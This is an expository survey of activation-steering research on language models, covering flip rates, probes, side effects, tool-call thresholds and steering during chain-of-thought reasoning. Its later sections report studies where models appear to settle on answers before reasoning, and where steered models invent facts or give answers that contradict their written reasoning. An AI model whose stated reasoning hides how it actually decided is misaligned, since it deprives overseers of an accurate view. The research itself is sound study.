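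Steering Llama toward Christianity changed its answer to the statement "I do not believe in God or follow the tenets of any religion" from yes to no. But the explanation that followed was that it is an AI without personal beliefs, which does not reflect Christian belief.

### The decisions that did not flip

Nelwan and Wicaksono counted 206 test inputs on which the model strongly opposed the trait answer. Of these, 155 (75.2%) did not flip under any method they tried, including exhaustive search. The most successful method flipped about a quarter of the 206.

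Exhaustive search had tried every set of up to three layers, so a better choice within that limit would not have flipped the remaining inputs. Nelwan and Wicaksono fixed the steering strength at 1 in advance, and they caution that other strengths or other ways of steering might succeed. By the margin argument, a decision far from the boundary needs a stronger push, so it is unsurprising that many did not flip at this strength.

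Steering harder does not solve the problem. When Nelwan and Wicaksono steered all 32 layers of Llama at strength 1, the average probability of the trait answer fell from 74–82% to almost exactly 50% on five of the six traits. A model that answers yes to every question would get the same result, since yes is the trait answer to half of them. Their examples fit this explanation. Where the trait answer was yes, its probability rose to 99% or 100%. On the question about God, where the trait answer was no, its probability fell from 15% to 7%, and Llama's explanation of its answer consisted of exclamation marks.

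Some behaviours are hard to steer across inputs. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours and had GPT-4.1 score the responses from 0 to 100. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and a plain instruction in the prompt scored 87.9. For imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored only 51.4, compared with 89.1 for the instruction. They suggest that a vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has but can't supply the facts an imitation needs.

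The size of the difference between the positive and negative examples used to build a vector had almost no correlation with steering success (−0.05).

### Information that a probe can read but steering cannot use

Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, found a sharper contrast between reading information from a model and controlling its decisions. They gave eight models text descriptions of technical drawings, listing each shape with its coordinates, and asked how two of the shapes were related. Each model chose from eight answers, such as parallel, tangent or no relation.

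A linear probe identified the relation from the activations with a macro-F1 between 0.68 and 0.72. Macro-F1 is a measure of accuracy that gives each answer equal weight, and guessing would score 0.125. When the models answered the question themselves, they scored between 0.03 and 0.34. Mistral-7B answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time.

Liang and colleagues then tried to steer three of the models from "no relation" to "parallel". They subtracted the average activation for unrelated shapes from the average for parallel ones, scaled the difference to length 1 and added it to the models' activations at strengths up to 8. At the highest strength, between 0% and 7% of decisions flipped to "parallel". Random directions of the same length flipped between 0.5% and 8.2%, so the vector had no reliable effect beyond that of a random direction.

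A second vector was meant to make a model judge that the shapes in the whole drawing are fully fixed, when it would otherwise judge that they can still move. It produced no targeted flips in any model, at any layer or strength tested. The experiment covered only these two changes, and stronger steering might have had more effect.

Reading a fact from the activations and controlling the model's decision depend on different directions. As with the answer letters, adding α·v changes the model's margin by about α·(g·v), where g is the margin's gradient. A probe multiplies the activation by weights w fitted to the fact in question, so its reading changes by α·(w·v).

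Nothing in the probe's training makes w similar to g. If v is perpendicular to g, the probe's reading can change from "no relation" to "parallel" while the margin barely changes.

A successful probe proves little about what a model has learned, because probes can also succeed on untrained models. Liang and colleagues repeated the probing on copies of the models with random weights. The probes still scored 0.48 to 0.55 on the relation between two shapes. On the state of the whole drawing, they scored 0.68 to 0.69, not far below the 0.72 to 0.74 for trained models. A network with random weights has learned nothing about geometry, so the probe must be reading information that the network passes on from the input. Some of what a probe finds in a trained model may also be passed on from the input.

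A model may also use the information in a form that varies from case to case, which one average vector would miss. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues added noise to one shape and kept the cases where this changed the probe's reading. Restoring the shape's original activation at layer 4 brought back the original reading 75% to 84% of the time. Restoring an activation brings back everything specific to that case, whereas steering adds the same vector in every case. However, they measured the effect of restoration on the probe and the effect of steering on the model's answers, so the result doesn't show that restoring activations can control the answers.

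Fine-tuning on 400 examples raised the three models' own scores from 0.09–0.14 to 0.64–0.70. The models can therefore learn the task, but fine-tuning changes their weights and may have created new features rather than connecting existing ones to the answer.

### Correct decisions that steering reverses

Steering can also reverse decisions that nobody wanted to change. In one comparison, Nelwan and Wicaksono steered every question at the layers that worked best on average. The table shows the number of changes over 2,400 test runs.

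| Layers steered | Changes to the trait answer | Changes away from it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 12 |
| 3 | 223 | 96 |
| 5 | 228 | 249 |

Going from one layer to five gained 88 wanted flips and cost 237 unwanted ones.

Steering flipped some answers even when the model was nearly certain of them. Nelwan and Wicaksono steered three layers and looked at questions where the trait answer was no and the model had originally answered no. About a third of the answers with an original probability below 0.99 flipped, compared with 12.4% of those with a higher probability. But the higher-probability group was four times as large, so it accounted for about 52 of the 84 flips.

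One way to limit the damage is to steer only where the model seems to be wrong. *Say What You Know* (Wei, Kong and colleagues, 2026) does this with Qwen3.5-9B, a model that also accepts images and video, on two-way judgements such as whether a meme is hateful. A linear probe on the model's last layer was usually more accurate than the model's own answer. If the probe and the model agree, the software keeps the answer. Otherwise, it adds a vector at a placeholder position in front of the image and runs the model again. A small trained network calculates the vector for each case, and the model's weights stay fixed.

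The table shows the share of originally correct judgements that became wrong.

| Method | Violence in videos | Hateful memes | Questions on medical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering every input | 18.4% | 19.1% | 16.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 11.6% | 13.4% | 8.6% |
| Steering only on disagreement | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.5% |

Steering every input still improved the overall F1 score on all three tasks, for example from 63.6 to 66.8 on memes. That score alone doesn't show that almost a fifth of the previously correct judgements became wrong.

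Much of the protection for the model's correct judgements follows from how accurate the probe and the model are and how often they disagree. On memes, they disagreed in 23.7% of cases, and the probe was right 74.3% of the time overall, compared with 65.8% for the model. Because there are only two possible answers, either the probe or the model is right in every disagreement. The probe was therefore right and the model wrong in about 16.1% of all cases, and the reverse was true in about 7.6%. That 7.6% is less than an eighth of the model's correct judgements, and the method can't harm the rest. If the probe were less accurate than the model, the same rule would expose more correct judgements than wrong ones to steering.

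When a steering network is trained only on cases where the probe and the model disagree, the probe's answer is always the opposite of the model's. The network can then produce the desired answer by reversing whatever the model was about to say, without using the image. Wei and colleagues call this the mirror shortcut. To prevent it, they also trained the network on cases where the two agreed and it had to leave the answer unchanged. When they forced the trained network to act on such cases in the video task, 91.5% of the answers stayed the same, compared with 83.6% without the extra training.

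As with the Persona classifier, a developer could report the probe's answer instead of steering the model. On memes, the probe was right 74.3% of the time and the steered model 75.3%. The advantage of steering was in the explanations. A judge model found that 86.8% of the steered model's explanations were supported by what was visible in the video. When the unsteered model had to explain the probe's answer, between 47.1% and 61.5% of its explanations were supported, depending on how it received that answer.

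### Side effects on other behaviours

Steering toward one behaviour also changes others. In the experiment by Bas and Novak, responses from steered models scored 44 out of 100 for relevance to the question, compared with about 80 for models given an instruction instead. Coherence fell from about 88 to 49. These averages include steering strengths well above the best one. As the strength rose, the intended behaviour became more pronounced and then faded, while relevance and coherence fell throughout.

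*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. It measured how strongly responses expressed a chosen concept and how each method affected fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to misuse. Side effects generally grew with the intended effect. Some steering methods made responses express the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt did, but all of these also had larger side effects on average. That average gives eleven measures equal weight, so a developer who cares about only one of them might reach a different conclusion.

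Side effects can also be worse on unfamiliar inputs. Yang and colleagues tested vectors built from average differences between examples on prompts in English and four other languages. The vectors increased expression of the concept by about 0.31 points in both cases, on a scale from 0 to 2. But relevance fell by 0.27 points in English and by 0.61 in the other languages, a difference that a developer would have missed by checking only the intended effect.

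In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such effects. They steered three models toward about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and a judge model scored the responses from 1 to 4 on each of 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects came from the particular vectors rather than from disturbing the model in general.

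The side effects between two behaviors often depended on which one was steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Developers sometimes check for side effects by measuring the angle between two steering vectors. That angle is the same whichever behavior is steered, so it can't predict opposite effects. The best measure of this kind explained at most 23% of the variation.

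Ong and colleagues instead predicted the effect of steering toward behaviour i on behaviour j as

(W·vᵢ)·rⱼ

Here vᵢ is the steering vector and rⱼ is a probe that reads behaviour j a few layers later. The matrix W estimates how a change at the steered layer carries over to the later one. Both W and the probes were fitted to ordinary, unsteered responses. For the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the forecast was right about whether behaviour j would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The forecast was less useful for predicting the size of an effect, which depended mainly on how easily behaviour j changes under any steering.

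Most of the remaining error came from the probes. When Ong and colleagues steered the model and gave the probes the actual change in activations, the predictions barely improved. So even knowing the correct activations was of limited help in predicting what the model would write.

A developer can use the forecast to choose which behaviours to test first, but it doesn't predict flips. Ong and colleagues scored written responses. A change of 0.2 points in how cautious a model sounds may reverse many of its loan decisions or none, depending on how close those decisions are to the boundary.

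## Moving a model's threshold for using a tool

A language model connected to tools, such as a calculator or a search engine, has to decide for each request whether to use one. (The tool questions in JevOut tested which tool a model picks, not whether it should use any.) Steering can make a model call tools more often, so that it makes some of the calls it had wrongly left out. This alone doesn't show better judgement, because a model that called a tool for every request would leave out none. Judgement improves only if the model gets better at telling the requests that need a tool from those that don't.

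### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal-detection theory measures these two things separately. Psychologists apply it wherever people have to tell two kinds of stimulus apart, as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. In the case of tools, a hit is a call when a tool is needed, and a false alarm is a call when none is needed. H is the share of needed calls that the model makes, and F is the share of the other cases in which it calls anyway. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.9) = 1.28 and z(0.1) = −1.28. Then

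sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ · [ z(H) + z(F) ]

Sensitivity is how well the model distinguishes requests that need a tool from requests that don't. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the model requires before it calls a tool. It is positive when the model leans toward not calling and negative when it leans toward calling. The table compares two models on 100 requests of each kind.

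| | Frequent caller | Rare caller |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| False alarms | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| d′ | 1.28 − 0 = 1.28 | 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28 |
| c | −½ · (1.28 + 0) = −0.64 | −½ · (0 − 1.28) = +0.64 |

The two models have the same accuracy and sensitivity, but the first should call the tool less often and the second more often. Shifting all of a model's margins by the same amount would do this. The shift changes the criterion but not the sensitivity, because the cases stay in the same order. With a criterion of zero, either model would have 74% hits and 26% false alarms, so its accuracy would rise only from 70% to 74%. Any further gain would require higher sensitivity.

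Real models with similar accuracy can have different criteria. On *When2Call*, a test by Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), a model can call a tool, ask for a missing detail, say that the tools can't help, or answer directly. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini have almost the same accuracy on this test, 0.65 and 0.64, when both kinds of case count equally, but their criteria are +0.76 and −0.64.

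### Questions in which the state decides the answer

Dong and colleagues built FLIPACT, a set of 1,880 questions about whether using a tool is wise in a physical situation. A humidifier is a good choice in a dry room and a bad one in a wet room, so knowing what a humidifier does is not enough to answer. Each situation has a whole number v for its state, with 0 as normal. Each tool has a direction δ, which is +1 or −1, and a strength μ from 1 to 3. The evidence for using the tool is how much closer it brings the state to normal:

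ΔU = |v| − |v + δ·μ|

The correct answer is yes if ΔU is above zero. The table works this out for two tools in two rooms.

| Room | Humidifier (+2) | Industrial dehumidifier (−3) |
|---|---|---|
| Very dry (v = −2) | 2 − 0 = 2, yes | 2 − 5 = −3, no |
| Dangerously wet (v = +3) | 3 − 5 = −2, no | 3 − 0 = 3, yes |

A tool can also push in the right direction but too far. An ice bath (−2) for someone who is slightly hot (+1) leaves the person slightly cold, so ΔU is 0 and the correct answer is no.

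Two language models rated the direction and strength of each tool, and the rule produced the answers from those ratings. No person checked the answers. A third model re-rated 150 of the tools and gave the same strength for only 67% of them, though its ratings never differed by more than one step. When Dong and colleagues altered the ratings at that rate, the ranking of the tested models hardly changed, and their measured bias against answering yes was only slightly smaller than with the original ratings.

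For each model, they fitted the curve

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a·(ΔU − τ)))

The slope a measures sensitivity, and τ, the level of evidence at which the curve reaches one half, measures the criterion. When τ is positive, the model outputs yes less often than it should.

### What 44 models answered

Dong and colleagues tested 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Within a model family, sensitivity mostly rose with size. In Qwen3, for example, it rose from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion. The exception was Qwen3.5, where sensitivity peaked at 9 billion.

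Most models had too high a threshold for answering yes. Of the 21 models that answered without reasoning first and had a well-determined criterion, 18 had a positive τ. The median model answered yes to 47% of the helpful uses, 40% of the slight overshoots and 15% of the harmful uses. No model answered yes reliably more often when the benefit was larger, so the answers apparently depended on whether a tool pushed in the right direction but not on how far it pushed.

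Models of the same size can have different criteria. Two releases of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had a τ of +2.18 (January 2025) and −1.10 (June 2025) but similar accuracy (61% and 64%). Based on the reported rates, the January release answered yes to about 44% of the questions where yes was right and 22% of those where it was wrong, compared with about 76% and 48% for the June release. A developer who replaced the January release with the June one would see little change in accuracy but far more tool use.

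Some of the reluctance to use the tool is a bias toward the word "no". Dong and colleagues also asked 16 of the models whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant using it. Four of them, three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B, mostly answered "no" to both versions of the question, and with this bias removed, their criteria were within one unit of zero. The other twelve were still reluctant, as was Jev, which can't have this bias because it returns a probability instead of a word.

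A model that is reluctant to call tools on FLIPACT may not be reluctant on other tests. Across 18 models, the correlation between τ and the criterion on When2Call was −0.01, and many models that were reluctant on FLIPACT called too readily on When2Call. Sensitivity was more consistent across tests, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.70 on three of four other tests and almost none on the fourth. The criterion also depends on the available options. On When2Call, Jev had a criterion of −1.15 when it judged whether to call, and +0.02 when it could also choose to ask the user or decline.

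Letting a model reason before it answers also leaves its weights unchanged. Reasoning raised sensitivity significantly only in models with 4 billion parameters or fewer. It mainly made several larger models answer "yes" more often.

### Steering toward more calls

To move the criterion, Dong and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict each model's own yes and no answers on FLIPACT from its activations. They then added the probe's direction to the activations while the model answered 600 When2Call questions, half of which needed a tool. For each model, they picked the strength that moved the criterion furthest toward calling while keeping d′ within 25% of its original value.

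| Model | Call rate | Criterion c | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B (January release) | 0.37 → 0.55 | +0.39 → −0.13 | −0.032 |
| gemma-2-9b | 0.24 → 0.29 | +0.78 → +0.59 | +0.002 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.47 → 0.50 | +0.10 → +0.01 | +0.005 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.56 → 0.60 | −0.18 → −0.32 | −0.022 |
| phi-4 | 0.57 → 0.59 | −0.30 → −0.33 | −0.038 |

All five models called tools more often, but none became much more accurate. When2Call's answers are letters, so a push toward the word "yes" can't explain the extra calls by itself. In Mistral, gemma and Qwen3-8B, the shift was at least three times as large as with random directions of the same length. In Qwen3.5-27B it was no larger than with random directions, and in phi-4 it disappeared when the researchers chose the strength on one half of the questions and measured the effect on the other. Of 16 models, 11 moved significantly toward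 calling tools, and only four passed all the checks.

A steering vector corrects some decisions and spoils others because it pushes every case toward calling a tool. The cases just short of the boundary flip, including some that need a tool and some that don't. In Qwen3-8B, steering produced 9 needed calls that the model had left out, such as one to check the status of a Delta flight. It also produced 21 calls that the model had been right not to make. In one of these, a user asked for a temperature reading without giving a period, and the steered model made up a period instead of asking. Three other decisions flipped from calling to not calling, one of them correctly. In total, steering corrected 10 decisions and spoiled 23, and the net loss of 13 is the drop of 0.022 in the table.

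Mistral's accuracy fell even though steering moved its criterion closer to zero, from +0.39 to −0.13. That shift alone should have raised accuracy slightly on an even mix of cases, so steering must also have made the model worse at telling the cases apart, which the 25% allowance permitted. When Dong and colleagues instead used 50 labelled examples to set the push, Mistral lost 17% of its d′ and about 2 points of accuracy.

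Mistral's starting point is also uncertain. On the full When2Call test of 3,652 questions, the unsteered model had a criterion of −0.04, compared with +0.39 in the steering runs. The steering runs used different software and cut replies off after 8 tokens instead of 64. Replies without a readable answer counted as not calling a tool, so the cut-off may explain some of the model's apparent reluctance to call one.

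### When the exchange is worth making

Mistral's call rate and accuracy together imply that steering added about 44 needed calls and 63 unneeded ones. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how often a tool is needed and what each error costs. If q is the share of requests that need a tool, steering is worth it when

q · (rise in H) · (cost of a missed call) > (1 − q) · (rise in F) · (cost of an unneeded call)

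For Mistral, H rose by about 0.15 and F by about 0.21. If half of the requests need a tool, this change is worthwhile when a missed call is more than about 1.4 times as harmful as an unneeded one. If the two errors are equally harmful, it is worthwhile when more than about 59% of requests need a tool. An unneeded web search does little harm, but an unneeded payment or file deletion may do a lot.

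Missed cases are especially dangerous when checking buildings for earthquake damage. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) used a model to identify unsafe buildings from photographs. It caught only 10 of 37 unsafe buildings, with no false alarms among the other 28. Zhou then added a vector associated with fear, built from emotional scenes that showed no structural damage. With the vector added, the model caught 28 of the 37, and the reported measures imply 10 false alarms. The criterion moved from +1.35 to −0.16. Random vectors of the same length had no significant effect.

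The estimate of d′ fell from 1.52 to 1.03, but accuracy on this two-way decision rose from 58% to 71% because the original criterion was so far from zero. The fall in d′ is uncertain, since there were no false alarms at the start and z(0) is infinite, so the starting value depends on a correction. Catching 18 more unsafe buildings is probably worth 10 unnecessary warnings, provided people inspect the buildings again before acting on the warnings.

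Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, found the opposite problem in six models, which called tools too often on When2Call. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to estimate each model's bias towards calling when its features for calling and not calling were equally active, then steered the model by the amount that should cancel this bias. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B, with d′ and c calculated from the reported rates.

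| Qwen3.5-9B | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 96.5% | 62.4% | 1.49 | −1.06 | 69.9% |
| Steered away from calling | 91.7% | 45.4% | 1.50 | −0.64 | 75.0% |
| Told to ask if details are missing | 67.7% | 20.6% | 1.28 | +0.18 | 73.0% |

Steering raised accuracy by 5 points with almost no change in sensitivity, as expected when a model starts far from the best criterion. The instruction brought the criterion closer to zero but lowered sensitivity, so it raised accuracy less. Steering left accuracy unchanged on one Gemma model and lowered it by 1.6 points on another.

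Qwen3.5-9B was too reluctant on FLIPACT but too ready to call a tool here, so a developer has to choose which way to steer a model using the task it will actually do. Dong and colleagues steered five models toward acting and ran each on five tests, and accuracy fell in 12 of the 25 combinations of model and test. When they used 50 labelled examples from each test to choose the direction and strength, 5 combinations improved, 19 stayed about the same and only Mistral on When2Call got worse.

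Adding a constant, chosen in the same way, to the score of one answer did at least as well as steering the activations. It improved 5 of the 20 combinations where it was possible and made none worse. A developer who can adjust the output probabilities may therefore have no reason to steer. Steering is still useful when the model writes a free-form reply, which has no single answer token to adjust.

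Raising sensitivity is harder. Dong and colleagues trained four models on the correct FLIPACT answers, which raised accuracy on unseen FLIPACT questions by 17 to 24 points. Training models to copy their own steered versions raised accuracy by only 1 to 5 points. The gain in sensitivity did not carry over reliably to other tests.

### Steering only the decisions that were wrong

In May 2026, Cheng, Fan and colleagues reported much stronger results in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They gave models arithmetic problems with a calculator and factual questions with a search tool. They counted a tool as necessary if the model failed the question at least once in ten attempts without it. They steered two models along a direction that predicted tool calls. Steering corrected between 66.2% and 100% of the wrong decisions, depending on the model, the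 task and the type of error.

These rates cover only decisions the model had gotten wrong. The researchers pushed it toward a tool call where it had wrongly left one out, and away from a call where it had made one unnecessarily. Because there were only two possible decisions, every flip was a correction, so the rates don't measure gains in accuracy. The researchers also tried several steering strengths before reporting the rates. Someone using the model on new questions wouldn't know which decisions were wrong or which way to push.

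Llama-3.1-8B's original decisions on the 4,000 arithmetic problems show how much this matters.

| | Called the calculator | Did not call |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator necessary | 419 | 1,204 |
| Calculator unnecessary | 335 | 2,042 |

Steering toward a call corrected all 1,204 missed calls, a corrective flip rate of 100%. Cheng and colleagues did not steer the 2,042 cases where the model was right not to call, so we don't know how steering would change the overall share of correct decisions. If it left those cases unchanged, the share would rise from 61.5% to 91.6%. If it flipped them all, the model would call the calculator every time, and the share would fall to 40.6%. The corrective flip rate would be 100% in both cases because it excludes decisions that were already correct.

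A fairer test used complete sets of unseen questions. A probe estimated from the model's activations whether the tool was necessary, and the software forced or blocked the call based on that estimate. If this changed a correct decision to a wrong one, it counted as an error. The table compares the resulting error rate with that of a model that never uses the tool. Such a model is wrong whenever the tool is necessary, so its error rate is the share of questions in the full collections that needed the tool.

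| Model and task | Model decides | Tool never used | Probe decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 14.4% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, factual questions | 30.5% | 26.3% | 19.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 40.6% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual questions | 28.7% | 27.9% | 15.9% |

The probe made fewer errors than the model in all four cases. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, removing the calculator could have produced most of the improvement, since the model mainly called it too often. For Llama on arithmetic, always calling and never calling both produce far more errors than the probe, so the probe must separate problems that need the calculator from those that don't better than the model's own decisions do. The probe learned to do this from labelled examples, and the software makes the model follow the probe's answer instead of moving the model's threshold.

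## Steering an answer the model has settled on before it writes it

In most of the steering experiments so far, the model answered straight away, but many models first write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought. This might protect a decision from steering, because the model can go back to the facts and correct an answer that doesn't fit them. It would offer little protection if the model had already settled on an answer before writing its reasoning.

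### Predicting the answer before the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for such early answers in five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes/no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism (such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima), whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from some premises. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the model then wrote its reasoning and answer.

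The researchers recorded the activation at that last colon, before the model had written anything. They subtracted the average activation for training questions the model went on to answer no from the average for those it answered yes. They used the result, w, as a probe. The more closely a new activation aligned with w, the more likely a yes. The table shows averages over the five models. AUC is the chance that a random yes case scores higher than a random no case, so guessing would give 0.5.

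| Task | Probe AUC | Accuracy gained by reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | +1.2 points |
| Social acceptability | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Sports | 0.910 | +9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | +9.7 points |

The probe was nearly perfect on the two tasks where reasoning hardly helped. On logical deduction, its scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.88, probably because the models work out more of the answer as they write.

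A high AUC doesn't show that a model has decided on an answer. An activation that represents "this sentence contains an anachronism" also predicts the final answer, because the models usually answer correctly. Steering along w tests whether this information affects the answer.

### Steering while the model reasons

Cox and colleagues added α·w at every token the model wrote, with strength α ranging from 2 to 20. They steered only cases where the model's original answer was correct, always toward the wrong answer. As a control, they used matched random directions orthogonal to w.

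*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) plots the flip rates without listing them, and summarises them as flips in over half of cases. Steering along w flipped more answers than steering along random directions, the control, for every model and task. But the control's flip rate levelled off near 50% at high strengths, which is the rate a model would produce if steering disrupted it so much that it could only guess between the two options. The evidence for w is therefore the difference between its flip rate and the control's. This difference was largest in the two largest models because random directions affected them less. The rates also exclude replies without a readable answer, which became more common as the strength rose.

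The steering continued while the model wrote its answer, so it may have partly changed the answer directly rather than through the reasoning. The researchers shuffled which letter meant yes, so a preference for one letter can't explain the flips, but a late push toward the meaning "yes" could. Cox and colleagues suggest testing this by stopping the steering before the answer.

They also had GPT-5-mini check the reasoning behind the flipped answers. The table shows its verdicts on a random sample of 200.

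| | Answer follows from the reasoning | Answer does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | 5 | 40 |
| At least one false premise | 47 | 108 |

All 200 answers were wrong, so the 5 in the first cell must be mistakes by the judge. In the 47 cases below it, the model made up a fact that supported the new answer. One model, steered toward calling a sentence about Lionel Messi plausible, wrote that he is a basketball player. In the 40 cases, the reasoning was correct but the answer contradicted it. One model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that they are.

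Cox and colleagues argue that a well-chosen false premise requires intact reasoning, so the flips can't all come from general damage. That is reasonable for the 47, but in more than half of the sample the premises were false and the answer still didn't follow from them. That share grew with steering strength, which suggests damage contributed to many of the flips. These counts are approximate, since the judge gave the same label only 81.5% of the time when it classified the sample again.

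### Flips with the written text held fixed

A second experiment stopped the steering before the model wrote its answer. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B some questions that followed a false claim, such as that the capital of France is New York, and others that asked what an ambiguous pronoun referred to. The models reasoned freely, wrote "Final answer:" and then answered. The paper uses "belief" to mean an activation that represents a possible answer, whether or not the model treats that answer as true.

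To find such activations, the researchers took them from the model's reasoning and inserted them into a separate run, in place of the x in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about New York, the activation represented New York. They picked an activation h′ that represented the answer the model had not chosen, went back to that point in the reasoning, and added h′ at regular intervals until just before the answer:

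new h = (h + α·h′) · ‖h‖ / ‖h + α·h′‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the original activation, so the formula changes the activation's direction but not its length.

| Added to the activations | Final answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| Activation for the unchosen answer | 28% |
| The same, with the written text held fixed | 19% |
| Activation unrelated to either answer | 6.5% |
| Random noise of the same length | 4.6% |

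The replies stayed coherent 94% of the time, so damaged reasoning probably doesn't explain the 28%. The paper also reports success rates of 67% to 85%, but these count any shift of the margin in the intended direction, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

Steering a model partway through its reasoning can affect the answer in two ways. It can change the words the model writes, which then influence the answer. It can also act without changing any words, because attention heads at later tokens draw on the altered activations of earlier ones. To rule out the first route, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues made the model reproduce its original reasoning word for word while they steered it, so only its activations differed from the unsteered run. Even then, 19% of answers flipped, and changed wording can't have caused those flips.

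The remaining 9 points are an inexact measure of the text's effect. The model wrote the original reasoning on its way to the original answer, so holding that reasoning fixed may also have worked against the steering.

The same reasoning can therefore come before two different answers. A reader could notice the mismatch if the reasoning clearly argued for the other answer, but not if it weighed both.

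The experiment doesn't show that the model's judgement of the facts changed, because an activation that represents New York may simply make the name "New York" more likely, much as some vectors favour an answer letter. The unrelated activation controls for disturbance but not for this effect on the name.

### Choosing between two documents

In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, questions with two documents that contradicted each other. One document might date Ireland's independence to 1922 and the other to 1985. Even when told to report any conflict, the model did so in only 35.3% of its answers, so the reader usually doesn't see that it chose between the documents. The model ran without written reasoning, so this experiment can't show whether reasoning protects a decision from being changed.

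The steering vector was the average activation for answers from the second document minus the average for answers from the first. It separated the two kinds of answer with an AUC of 0.994 at the answer tokens, but much less well at the end of the prompt. The researchers applied it at the end of the prompt and the first few tokens of the answer, on 100 questions with the documents in both orders.

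| Steering | Flips to the second document | Flips to the first document | Answers using the second document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 51.5% |
| Toward the second | 41 | 1 | 74.7% |
| Toward the first | 1 | 35 | 32.2% |
| Random direction | – | – | 51.0–52.3% |

Of the 200 original answers, 97 used the first document, and steering flipped 41 of these (42%) to the second. Steering towards the first document flipped 35 of the other 103 (34%). The random direction favoured neither document, though any flips in opposite directions would have cancelled out.

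The result was much weaker in Gemma 3 1B. The vector changed the chosen document in 28 of 960 runs, 27 of them in the intended way, while a random direction changed it in 2. The runs covered 240 questions, each with two document orders and two steering directions. In half of the runs, the vector pushed toward the document the model was already using, so an intended flip was possible in only 480 runs and happened in 5.6% of those. The steering also changed the wording of 83 answers, compared with 39 for the random direction. Assefa and Cho steered Gemma at a different strength and only while it was responding, so the low rate doesn't show that Gemma is harder to steer than Qwen.

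Reporting the conflict depended on a different direction in a later layer. Steering along it made Qwen mention the conflict in 29 of 109 cases where the instruction alone had failed, and adding a second direction raised this to 46. A model can therefore change which document it uses without reporting the conflict more often.

A larger model was about as easy to steer when a document contradicted what the model had learned in training. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) steered OLMo-2-7B toward the document and flipped 215 of the 500 choices (43%) that had gone against the document. Under the same steering, the model was still right 97.4% of the time when the document agreed with its training.

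### Models trained to reason

The models Cox and colleagues tested can write out reasoning, but their developers did not specifically train them to reason at length before answering. When the researchers repeated the experiment on one model with that training, GPT-OSS-20B, steering changed almost none of its answers, even on anachronisms, where the probe's AUC was above 0.9. The researchers suggest that models trained this way depend more on what they write.

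Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found the opposite in two other models trained to reason, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Before each model had written any reasoning, a probe predicted whether it would call a tool, with an AUC above 0.9. The researchers then steered with the difference between the average activations for calling a tool and not calling one. Qwen3-4B can also answer without reasoning, so the effect of steering can be compared directly with and without it. Each figure in the table comes from 100 decisions at the highest steering strength.

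| Test and direction of steering | Flips with reasoning | Flips without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| When2Call, toward calling | 62% | 29% |
| When2Call, away from calling | 49% | 18% |
| BFCL, toward calling | 53% | 27% |
| BFCL, away from calling | 26% | 20% |

These decisions were easier to flip when the model reasoned. One likely cause is that the software steered every token, so a longer reply received more steering, and the steered text also influenced what the model wrote next. A vector for an unrelated true/false decision did not flip any of these decisions.

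The result for GPT-OSS-20B may reflect the steering method more than training. That model activates only part of its network for each token, and Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments because they thought it would need a different technique.

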